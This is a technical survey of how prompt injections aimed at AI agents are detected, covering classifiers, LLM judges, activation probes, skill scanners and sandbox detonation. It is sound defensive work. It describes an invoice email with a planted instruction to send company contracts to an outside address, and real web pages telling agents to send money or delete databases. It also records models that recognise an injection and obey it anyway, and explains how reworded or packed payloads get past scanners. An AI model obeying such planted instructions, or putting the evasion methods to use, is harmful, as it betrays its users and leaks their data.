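# Detecting prompt injection by running an agent on the content: sandbox detonation compared with classifiers and language-model judges

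## Injected instructions and the two ways to look for them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a user's task. It may run shell commands, open web pages, search a mailbox, edit files or send messages, and much of what it reads along the way comes from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in that material, hoping the agent will act for the attacker instead of the user. Defenders have two basic ways to look for such content before it reaches an agent with real access. They can check the text using rules or a model, or they can run an agent on it in an isolated environment and judge the content by what the agent does.

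### Why an agent can mistake data for orders

A language model takes in one sequence of text, its context, and predicts what comes next. In an agent, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the output of every tool the agent has used. When the agent opens an email, its body joins the same sequence as the request to open it. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a post by technical staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, traces the weakness that attackers exploit to this single input. An attacker only has to put a task of their own inside text that looks like ordinary data.

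SQL injection is a similar problem that engineers have solved. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing in advance which part of the input can act as a command. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent, because inside the model there are only tokens. Developers can mark off untrusted text, or train a model to rank instructions above anything that arrives as data. Both make a hijack less likely, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the untrusted text.

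People already put injected instructions on public web pages. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden text instructing any AI system that reviews adverts to approve it, and the researchers counted 24 separate attempts on that page. They know of no confirmed case in which such text has fooled a working ad checker. Other pages they found contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a payment account or to delete a database.

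### An invoice with an extra line

Suppose an assistant has access to a company's mailbox and shared files, and its user asks it to enter the amount and due date from a supplier's emailed invoice in the accounts. The email contains a real invoice, but also an instruction for the assistant to send the company's other supplier contracts to an outside address. If the assistant complies, it will search the shared files and send what it finds to that address, and the user may see only a correctly entered invoice. The injected instruction is the payload, the part of the content that produces the harmful action.

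Discarding the email would stop the attack but also lose the invoice. *ActGuard* (2026), which proposes checking each of an agent's actions just before it happens, argues that filtering in general has this problem, because a tool's output can contain legitimate guidance for the task alongside malicious instructions, and an indiscriminate filter removes both.

The wording of the line is not enough to identify it as an attack, so even a good search for suspicious sentences can't settle the question. In a security article about invoice fraud, the same sentence is an example. Sent to a human bookkeeper, who can call the supplier to check, it is an ordinary request, and it may be legitimate if the outside address belongs to the company's auditors. It becomes dangerous when an agent with access to email treats it as an order.

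Large-scale searches for injections also find many pages that only discuss them. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches but kept only 12,075 after checking the context of each phrase. The rest were tutorials, documentation, code examples and news stories about prompt injection. In a similar sweep, *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google found that a naive search mostly returned research papers, educational posts and security articles.

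Even a genuine injection may not be hostile. Khodayari and colleagues added results from two other search services to their own, and about a quarter of the injections they confirmed came from people trying to protect personal information or copyright from automated scrapers. Only 13 out of 15,387 tried to extract data. Google found site owners who just wanted AI summaries to include useful context, though it also measured a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. A search for known phrases will also always miss some injections because, as David C points out, an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

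The fact that decides whether an action is legitimate often lies outside the text. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a detector that reads logs of agents' actions, gives the example of forwarding a document, which is routine collaboration if the recipient is among the user's known contacts but may be theft otherwise. The log entry for the action does not show which it is. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests the same ambiguity in agents that manage computer networks. Some scenarios had only a ticket claiming that a manager had approved a configuration change, while others had real approval in a separate record that an attacker could not edit. Blocking the configuration tool outright stopped every legitimate change. Checking the record let all the legitimate changes through and allowed no unsafe action in 240 attack runs, though this result depends on the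 record being trustworthy.

### Presence, obedience and harm

Whether content contains an injection, whether a given agent obeys it, and whether harm results are separate questions that are easily confused. The invoice email contains an injection regardless of what an agent does with it. Obedience depends on the agent, since one model may enter the invoice and ignore the extra line while another starts gathering contracts. Harm also depends on permissions and circumstances. For example, an agent that cannot send mail outside the company may obey the injection and leak nothing.

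An injection counts as successful when the agent carries out the planted task, which is how CAISI scores its tests. If the agent ignores it, it is only an attempt. Attempts can far outnumber successes. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections they had collected, in four page formats. Small models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of runs and closed-source models in 0.6%. These rates probably reflect the crudeness of injections now on the web more than what a determined attacker could do, and summarising a page is much less risky than acting on a mailbox.

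An agent may also follow an injected instruction in one run and ignore it in the next, because a model's output is partly random. In CAISI's tests, attacks on an agent built on a model from October 2024 succeeded 57% of the time on average across five planted tasks. When the testers allowed 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. The model is old and the percentages will have changed, but models' output is still partly random, so a single run of the invoice email without suspicious behavior is weak evidence that the email is safe.

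A model that can spot an injection often follows it anyway. Khodayari and colleagues saw six cases in which a model pointed out the malicious instruction and still complied, for instance by switching to German. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injected web pages, tested fifteen models on two separate jobs, judging a page and carrying out a task on it. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged that injection when judging the page. The models differed widely, with Anthropic's Sonnet 5 both flagging and following the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

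A model that reads the page before the agent does could have caught about three-quarters of the injections that worked, although *BrowseSafe++* also found that strong detectors reject many benign pages. Defenders cannot count on an agent to protect itself just because its model recognises attacks when asked about them.

Most detectors check whether an injection is present. *BASIS* (2026), which tries to predict whether a particular model would follow an injection, criticises this approach because a system that refuses every input containing an injection also refuses those the model would have ignored. Whether that is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. A company filtering its own assistant's mail may care only about whether the assistant would obey, but a marketplace that serves many different agents has good reason to remove an attempted attack even if the agent it tested ignored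 it.

Harm should be measured separately from success rate, because some injected instructions do far more damage than others. CAISI's five planted tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. An average success rate across these tasks doesn't show how harmful the successful attacks were.

### Skills, which agents are supposed to obey

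Unlike emails and web pages, which are meant to be data, a skill contains instructions that an agent is meant to follow. It is an installable package that gives the agent a new ability, such as filling in a company's tax forms. Agent Skills, the format's official site, describes a folder with one required instruction file, SKILL.md, and any optional scripts, templates or reference documents. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and follows them, running the bundled code if needed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created the format, and its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* dates the format's release as an open standard to December 2025.

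*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that within months a single marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills, most of them unvetted community contributions. It also describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed over 300 malicious skills on one marketplace and passed off a password-stealing program as something the user had to install first. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes 703 malicious skills found in the wild, gives similar examples, such as reading credentials under the label "authentication setup" and collecting files under the label "context synchronization".

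Injected instructions are harder to identify in a skill than in an invoice. Instructions addressed to the agent are already suspicious in an invoice, but every skill consists of them, so a reader has to work out whose purpose they serve. The payload may be in the prose, in a script, or split between the two.

### Reading and running

Static analysis means judging content by reading it, without running anything. It can use a set of rules, a classifier (a trained model that scores how likely content is to be an injection) or an LLM judge (a general language model that gets the content in a prompt and returns a verdict). Dynamic analysis means running something on the content and recording what happens.

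The second idea comes from malware analysis. MITRE D3FEND's *Dynamic Analysis*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques, describes opening or executing a suspect file in an artificial environment to find out whether it is malicious, and gives "malware detonation" as another name for this. Detonating an item means running it deliberately, in isolation, to see what it does. The isolated environment is a sandbox, which records actions and should keep any damage inside. The US government's standard catalogue of security controls also includes the practice. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-44* reproduces the catalogue's text on "detonation chambers", where organisations open email attachments and links before these can do harm elsewhere. Unlike a malicious program, an injected sentence does nothing until a model reads it, so the sandbox needs a test agent, and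 somebody has to choose its model, tools and task.

Reading content is faster than running an agent on it. A scanner can check the invoice email on arrival, without anyone having to set up a mailbox, invent a task and wait for an agent to finish. At a large enough scale, however, even reading can be too slow. Khodayari and colleagues judged trained detectors too resource-intensive for 1.2 billion pages and used phrase matching instead. Reading also doesn't depend on how any one agent behaves. A scanner can report the line about the contracts even if today's assistant would ignore it, which matters because a different assistant might not. A scanner can also examine all the text it receives, including an instruction that applies only on the last day of the month. MITRE D3FEND lists behaviour that waits for a date or a command as a known weakness of short test runs.

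The argument for running an agent on the content is that an attacker can change an injection's wording much more freely than the action it is meant to cause. The line in the invoice email could be worded in many ways, but the attack succeeds only if the contracts are sent to an outside address, and a sandbox can record that. Ji and colleagues base their detector on the same reasoning, arguing that evasion can change how a payload looks but that a malicious payload must still produce observable effects. Running can also expose a false description. *SkillSentry* (2026), a system that tests skills by executing them, reports a skill whose documentation promised a safeguard. A scanner called Skill Vetter accepted the documented safeguard and predicted that the skill was normal, but when *SkillSentry* ran it, the skill deleted files recursively without asking for confirmation. Running does not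 settle every case, because legitimate content also changes what an agent does, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes. The genuine half of the invoice email, for example, is supposed to make the assistant act.

### Counting mistakes

A detector can miss a malicious item or flag a benign one, and three numbers describe how often it does so. Recall is the share of malicious items that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoice emails, 20 of them with an injected line, and its detector gives these results:

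| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Benign | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The detector caught 18 of the 20 malicious emails, so its recall is 90%. It also flagged 49 of the 980 benign emails, a false-positive rate of 5%. Of its 67 alarms, 18 were right, so its precision is only 27%. On a test set of 500 malicious and 500 benign emails, the same detector would flag 450 of the malicious emails and 25 of the benign ones, and its precision would be 95%. Benchmarks often contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real mail does, so their precision figures are a poor guide to how many false alarms a user will see.

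*MalSkillBench* ran the static mode of Cisco's skill scanner on its collection, in which about half the skills are malicious. The scanner raised 384 false alarms and missed 2,541 malicious skills, giving a precision of 78.5% and a recall of 35.6%. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of a little under 10%. If only one skill in a hundred were malicious, as might happen in a marketplace, fewer than four in a hundred alarms would be correct at the same rates.

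All three numbers also depend on what the testers count as malicious. If the test agent ignores the extra line in the invoice email, the sandbox raises no alert. That is a miss if the testers count every email that contains an injected instruction, but a correct pass if they count only emails whose instructions the agent obeys. A classifier with 90% recall on labelled text and a sandbox with 90% recall on hijacked runs may therefore catch quite different sets of emails.

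## Classifiers and language-model judges that read the content

A text classifier is the easiest detector to add to an agent, because neither the agent nor its model has to change. It sits between the agent and its tools and scores each email, page or file before the agent reads it. An LLM judge can sit in the same place, and a skill marketplace can use either one to check a package before listing it. Both depend only on the text they receive, so an attacker can keep changing the text until it passes.

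### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Developers build a classifier by training a small language model on texts labelled as containing an injection or not. The model outputs one number, z, for each text, and a fixed formula, s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model's weights until texts with injections score close to 1 and benign ones close to 0.

Most classifiers accept only short texts. The fifteen tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) have limits between 512 and 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so longer documents must be split. The text detector trained in *BrowseSafe++* scores overlapping stretches of 512 tokens and gives the page the highest score, so a planted sentence counts as much on a long page as on a short one.

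A threshold, often 0.5, turns the score into a decision. If the invoice email scores above it, the system drops the email or stops and asks a person. Otherwise the email enters the agent's context unchanged. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

False alarms add up quickly in an agent because one task may involve reading many tool outputs, and a single flag can stop the task. Liu measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, by replaying the correct tool calls for 97 tasks with no injections. One detector from the company Protect AI flagged 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs, enough to interrupt 69.1% of the tasks. Another, PIGuard, gave the highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had changed. The best detector in the study, from Horizon-Labs, flagged none of the outputs.

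Benign outputs far outnumber attacks in normal use, so Liu compared the detectors at thresholds that flag 1% of benign outputs. BIPIA, in the table below, is an older benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and programming answers. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and Liu added attacks to its product names.

| Detector | Recall on BIPIA | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench |
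|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A buyer who relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which misses almost every injection on AgentDojo. Across all fifteen detectors, the BIPIA and AgentDojo rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.01). False-positive rates were more consistent. A detector that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench too.

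Liu traces the differences to training data. PIGuard's published training set includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also includes 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short, free-standing prompts. This did not help PIGuard detect them inside tool outputs, where it caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen in training and 55.8% of those it had not. The Horizon-Labs detector was trained on agent-style inputs and shares no data with any of the three benchmarks. A classifier therefore seems to work on text that has the same form as its training examples, and whether it was trained on the attack's wording matters less. Only two detectors had enough published data for this check, so the explanation is well supported for them and plausible for the rest.

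Classifiers built to screen conversations with chatbots also fail to stop many attacks that arrive in files and terminal output. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested such classifiers on a subset of cases chosen because attacks often worked there. Attacks succeeded in 58.2% of runs with no defence and in about 44% with the classifiers in place.

### Detectors that read a model's activations

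A detector can also use the activations of the agent's own model, which are the numbers each layer produces for every token as the model processes text. A linear probe turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a score. The agent's model has to process the text anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) note in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs in many of its products. A company that can only use a model through someone else's service usually can't see the activations, so it can't build a probe.

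Studies of probes usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign item. Suppose two injected emails score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The injected email has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still raise many false alarms if its threshold is set too low.

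Probes can score very well on this measure. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a set with difficult benign examples, while one of Protect AI's text classifiers reached 0.709. Two studies from October 2026 examined what such scores reflect.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separated attacks that worked from attacks that failed. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and used another language model to judge whether each response had followed the injected instruction. On Qwen, 800 attacks succeeded, and on Gemma 569 did. They then compared the successful and unsuccessful attacks separately with the same 1,000 benign prompts, using five detection methods:

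| Method and what it reads | Qwen: successful | Qwen: unsuccessful | Gemma: successful | Gemma: unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield: a probe trained to separate injected from clean prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens: attack-related concepts in the activations | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker: attention moving away from the user's instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
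| Role Confusion: untrusted text represented like a system instruction | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe: whether the model has just met an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens, which check whether an attack is present, did better on attacks that failed than on those that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection leaves a strong trace in the model but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtle one may leave a weaker trace and influence the response more. Attention Tracker, which measures something closer to that influence, did best on attacks that succeeded.

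In *BASIS*, which Gupta and Tembey also cite, a probe that detected whether an injection was present had an AUROC of 1.000, but only 0.707 when used to predict which attacks would succeed. A probe trained on success averaged 0.953. This supports treating the presence of an injection and the model's obedience to it as separate detection targets. Gupta and Tembey's own numbers are less certain because they used two models of similar size and one prompt layout, and adapted the methods to fit that layout. They acknowledge that differences in wording, length or attack type could explain part of the pattern.

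Kale and Vishwanath found that a probe can also score well by tracking features of the conversation. In the usual test on AgentDojo, the positive examples are moments when an agent has just read an injection, and the negatives are other moments in the same attacked runs, so the two groups differ in timing and in the amount of new text in front of the agent. A simple model given none of the text, only seven numbers describing position in the conversation and the lengths of the prompt and tool outputs, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

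They then built fairer comparisons. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike puts a harmless notice inside the attack's formatting. They also tried ordinary instructions meant for people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. At the default threshold, in applications the probe had seen during training, the median results across six open models were:

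| | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual probe | 80% | 98% | 90% |
| Probe trained with clean twins and look-alikes | 17% | 11% | 33% |

The second probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, at a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs. Similar training data also cut the share of look-alikes that a simple text classifier flagged from 81% to 4%. The problem therefore came largely from the training examples rather than the use of activations.

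The improvement carried over only partly to new applications. The retrained probe still raised few false alarms on clean twins and look-alikes, but at the default threshold it flagged only 58% of attacks written without special formatting, compared with 95% for the usual probe. When Kale and Vishwanath set each probe's threshold using the new application's normal traffic, the usual probe stopped 87% of the successful attacks and the retrained probe stopped 74%. The usual probe scores most clean twins below this strict threshold, which hides its reliance on position. An operator who can tune the threshold on real traffic may therefore gain less from the better training data than the first comparison suggests.

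### Asking a language model for a verdict

An LLM judge works from a prompt that describes what counts as an injection, so it needs no training examples. *BrowseSafe++* gives its judges a short policy with definitions and an example, and instructs them to treat legitimate web content as safe unless malicious intent is clear. They must return 0 or 1 with a brief explanation. Each judge receives one version of one page, without the user's task.

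Liu's two judges get more context, since they read the user's request along with one tool output. They decide whether the output is pushing the assistant beyond that request, and the score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" compared with "No". Having the request helps with the invoice email, because the user asked for an amount and a due date and never mentioned the supplier contracts.

The question put to the judge also limits what it catches. On AgentDojo, where every planted task is an action, Liu's two judges caught 57% and 55% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate. On BIPIA they caught 15% and 8%. Some of BIPIA's attacks ask for unrelated work or change how the assistant writes its answer, and Liu found that the judges' question covers only some attack goals. Both judges were small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so frontier models could do considerably better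 with the same prompt.

*BrowseSafe++* reports results for frontier models detecting injections in web pages. Its dataset contains 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except for an injection in one, and 32,187 of the injections come from live websites. The table below gives results on the test pages in HTML. F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100.

| Detector | F1 | Benign pages flagged |
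|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, a trained classifier | 98.29 | 1.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra as judge | 91.55 | 14.32% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 89.32 | 20.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | 88.22 | 25.32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | 86.50 | 4.03% |

BrowseSafe-Guard has only 0.8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. Its developers trained it on pairs of pages, each containing an injected page and its clean copy, and penalized it whenever the injected page did not score sufficiently higher. Like Kale and Vishwanath's clean twins, the pairs stop the classifier from relying on a page's topic or layout. Its lead was smaller on Markdown pages, where it scored 93.26 and flagged 7.40% of benign pages.

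The comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it was trained on injections from the same sources as the test pages, while the judges had only a prompt. The team kept a page only if it received at least four of six votes from three language models for containing an injection. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about injections that language models tend to miss.

The format of a page affected detection even when every version contained the full injection. In Markdown, recall was about 14 to 16 points lower for three kinds of attack, including those that manipulate the agent's role, but only about 4 points lower for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions. Testing a judge on HTML may therefore give a misleading result if the agent reads Markdown.

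A judge may also refuse to answer. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. An operator has to decide whether a refusal blocks the page. If it does, refusals and ordinary false alarms together block almost a quarter of clean HTML pages.

The more serious difficulty is that a judge is also a language model, and it reads the email in the same context as its instructions, so hostile text in the email may influence its verdict. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this by appending an instruction to attacks. A judge built on Qwen2.5-7B then missed 31 attacks it had caught before and caught 10 it had missed. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a trained classifier, still caught every attack it had caught before and flagged 108 more, because the added text contained words typical of injections.

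The judge outperformed two classifiers on one unfamiliar group of hijacking attacks in the same study. Its AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.62 for Prompt Guard 2 and 0.42 for a Protect AI classifier, which is worse than chance. However, text inside the content could change the judge's verdict more easily. A larger model may be harder to influence, but this test used only one small judge.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

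Most of these figures come from fixed sets of attacks, but a real attacker can see whether an injection gets through and revise it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences this way, including four detectors: Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. Their automated search used each detector's score and verdict to improve the next attempt. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

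Few attackers can see a detector's score as they work, so those rates may be too high for a detector whose output is private. But in a competition the team ran, more than 500 people with only limited feedback also produced hundreds of successful attacks on systems with detectors. Many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful and looked like routine workplace instructions, so a detector sensitive enough to catch them would also flag a lot of genuine business text. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may send a large share of the attacks an ordinary mailbox receives.

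Later work has found much the same with newer detectors. In *BrowseSafe++*, an automated attacker revised injections against an agent built on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page first. The detector blocked 94.53% of pages carrying the original injections, but revision undid most of that protection:

| Share of 1,024 tasks on which an attack succeeded | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
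|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |

The detector slowed the attacker down, which helps if each attempt takes a lot of resources or is likely to be noticed. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the agent and detector avoids these problems. The detector also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed on clean pages from 97.85% to 91.21%.

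Activation probes can fail in the same way. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, an attacker with full access to the model optimised text against one probe and reduced its recall from 1.00 to 0.48, at a threshold that flags 5% of benign items. The same text reduced a text classifier's recall only from 0.625 to 0.600. If an attacker knows about only one of two detectors that use different signals, the other may therefore still catch the attack, but the attacks by Nasr and colleagues show that a combination can still fail against an attacker who tests against all of it.

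The models behind agents have since improved, and fixed injections rarely work on frontier models. But Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that more capable automated attackers still succeed against them.

### Scanners for skills

A skill scanner examines a whole package, usually before installation. Ji and colleagues surveyed nine and found three main techniques, often in combination:

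- Pattern rules search the files for suspicious strings, such as commands that download a program or paths where credentials are stored.
- Code analysis parses the scripts to work out what they can do. One scanner compares the result with the permissions that the skill declares.
- A language-model stage puts readable files into a prompt and asks for a verdict.

In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran several scanners on a benchmark of 91 malicious and 50 benign tasks, each with an installed skill. Ten of the malicious tasks use real skills from a public marketplace. The researchers made the other 81 by adding harmful behaviour to popular benign skills, usually as part of a plausible workflow.

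| Scanner | Malicious tasks flagged (of 91) | Benign tasks flagged (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0 | 0 |
| Cisco, static rules | 26 | 5 |
| MalBench, static rules | 31 | 7 |
| MalBench, with a language model | 44 | 3 |
| SkillScan, with a language model | 50 | 4 |
| *AgentTrap*'s own LLM judge | 80 | 2 |

VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, detected none of the malicious skills. Antivirus signatures look for known files, strings and web addresses, but much of the harmful behaviour here consists of ordinary-looking instructions to an agent. Most of the skills were also new, and the researchers had replaced dangerous addresses with harmless ones, which made the skills harder for signatures to detect. The result is good evidence that signatures do not generalise to new malicious skills, but it does not show how many known ones they would catch.

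The scanners with a language-model stage did better than static rules. *AgentTrap*'s own judge caught 80 of the 91 attacks, while SkillScan, the best scanner from outside the project, missed 41. The gap shows how much the question in the prompt matters, since *AgentTrap*'s judge used a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and was asked whether the skill would lead to unsafe behaviour during an ordinary task. Its score is probably higher than it would be on attacks designed by somebody else, because the team that wrote the prompt also built the benchmark and drew on its own knowledge of likely attacks.

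None of those skills had been altered to get past a particular scanner. Ji and colleagues examined what happens when skills are altered this way, using 1,613 real malicious skills from the archive of a public marketplace and eight scanners. They identified two gaps between what a scanner checks and what an agent runs. The first is that the same harmful action can be written in many ways, while rules match only a limited set of strings and an LLM judge assesses only the wording it receives. The second is that every scanner in the survey skips some content, such as certain folders, binary files or file types not on its list, to save money and avoid false alarms. Two pattern-based scanners read only the main instruction file.

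The researchers exploited the first gap by changing a skill's appearance and the second by packing the payload so that it stayed hidden from the scanner until an agent used the skill. They counted a bypass when a scanner passed a skill it had previously flagged, with the payload still in place. Changing the appearance bypassed five of the scanners more than 80% of the time, and the lowest rate they report for any static scanner was 67.7%. Packing bypassed all six static scanners at least 96% of the time. It also bypassed the two scanners with a language-model stage more than 90% of the time, though the team tested these on a sample of 100 skills because of the cost.

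The changes did not stop skills from helping with ordinary tasks. Ji and colleagues applied them to the skills in a separate benchmark of 87 tasks and ran two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Codex completed 52.6% of tasks with the original skills, 53.5% after a change of appearance and 55.5% after packing. Claude Code showed no loss either. Malicious skills generally remained harmful too, since SkillDetonate, the sandbox detector in the same paper, recorded malicious effects from most of the altered ones it ran.

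These rates are for an attacker who could read the scanners' rules and rescan a skill after every change, because the scanners are open source. A marketplace that kept its rules private and limited submissions would be harder to evade, but Ji and colleagues did not measure by how much.

A broader judge also held up better than the fixed-rule scanner. On 622 real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench*, Cisco's scanner flagged 98.6% of the originals but only 10.1% after a change in their appearance. A general agent asked whether each skill was malicious flagged 84.1% before the change and 79.4% after it. Packing the skills reduced the agent's recall to 56.6%. The agent also flagged 38% of benign skills packed in the same way, presumably because unpacking hidden content looks suspicious whatever the content is.

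A marketplace could accept those false alarms and reject any package with parts its scanner cannot read. That would close much of the second gap, but it would also reject packages from honest developers who ship compressed or binary files. It would not help catch harmful instructions in plain text that look like a normal part of the job.

### The case for reading

Checking content by reading it is cheap enough to do for everything. BrowseSafe-Guard processed 1,000 pages for about $0.18 on a rented graphics processor, while the frontier models cost between $18.95 and $180.61. A detector as cheap as BrowseSafe-Guard will remove many crude injections, even if a determined attacker can beat it.

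Retraining can also correct particular weaknesses, as it did for Kale and Vishwanath's false alarms, but it has to continue because the attacks change. *BrowseSafe++* reports 42, 72 and 19 previously unrecorded combinations of attack type, position and goal in the first three quarters of 2026, respectively. The training data of a classifier trained once on the 2025 data would have included none of them.

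The best argument for reading the content is that it can find an instruction that no test run has triggered. *AgentTrap* used GPT-5.4-mini both to read skills and to power a simple agent that ran them. The model flagged 80 of the 91 malicious tasks when it read the skills, while the attack succeeded in 43 when the agent ran them. In the other 48 runs, either the attack did not trigger or the record contained no evidence of it, so someone watching for a completed attack would have found nothing to report. The harmful text was still in the skills, and 64 attacks succeeded when the same model ran in the Codex framework.

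## One-step tests of whether content changes a model's output

A defender can test how a model reacts to content without building a sandbox. With one or two extra model calls, the defender can check whether the content changes the model's output in a way that only an injected instruction would explain. Like a sandbox, these tests measure the content's effect on a model, but they require far fewer resources because no tool has to run and the defender checks only the model's next output.

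### Known-answer detection

The simplest of these tests gives a model a trivial job and checks whether the content distracts it. The defender picks a random string k, the secret key, and writes an instruction s telling the model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows. The suspect content x comes next. If the key is missing from the reply, something in the content has probably pulled the model away from its job. With g for the detection model and ‖ for joining two texts, the rule is:

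flag x if k ∉ g(s‖x)

*PromptLocate* (2025), a paper about finding the injected part of a text, traces the idea to a social media post that researchers later formalised.

Suppose the key is QHTRWLM and x is the supplier's invoice email. If the email is clean, the model should reply "QHTRWLM", and the email passes. If it contains the extra line about the supplier contracts, a model that obeys the line might start drafting a message to the outside address, or apologise that it can't open any files. Neither reply contains the key, so the defender flags the email. The model has no tools during the test, so no contracts can leak.

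The test can produce both false alarms and missed attacks. If a clean invoice asks the recipient to confirm receipt, the model may do that instead of repeating the key, which causes a false alarm. The test misses an attack if the model ignores the injected line and repeats the key. It also misses an attack if the model repeats the key and then obeys the line, because the test only checks that the key appears somewhere in the reply.

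The test therefore needs a detection model that is easy to hijack. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried it with two models that other researchers had trained to resist injections, using each as both the detector and the model to be protected. Against optimised attacks, the test missed 99% of injections with one model and 95% with the other. Most of the missed injections also failed against the application, but 4% to 5% succeeded. A model can resist an injection while repeating a key and still follow it during a different task.

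### Training a model to be easy to hijack

DataSentinel trains the detection model to be more vulnerable to injections than an ordinary model. The training is a game between a defender, who adjusts the detection model, and a simulated attacker, who adjusts the injected text.

Let ℓ(k, g(s‖x)) be a loss that is low when the model is likely to output the key. Write x for clean content and x′ for content with an injection. The defender adjusts g to minimise the average of

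β·ℓ(k, g(s‖x)) − ℓ(k, g(s‖x′))

The first term rewards the model for repeating the key after clean text, and the second rewards it for losing the key after injected text. The attacker chooses x′ to maximise

−ℓ(k, g(s‖x′)) − α·ℓ(y, f(t‖x′))

Here f is the application's own model, t is the application's instruction and y is the output the attacker wants. A good x′ leaves the key in the detector's reply and still hijacks the application. The weights α and β were both 1 in the main experiments.

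In each of three training rounds, an automated search improves a short string that joins the clean text to the injected instruction, and the defender then retrains the detection model on the results. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor, which would cost $0.90 to rent.

Liu and colleagues tested the result on seven text-processing jobs, such as spam detection and summarisation. The table shows the range across jobs for the untrained test and for DataSentinel, both using Mistral-7B.

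| | Untrained test | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Clean texts flagged | 1–10% | 0–1% |
| Missed: strongest existing attack | 0–21% | 0–1% |
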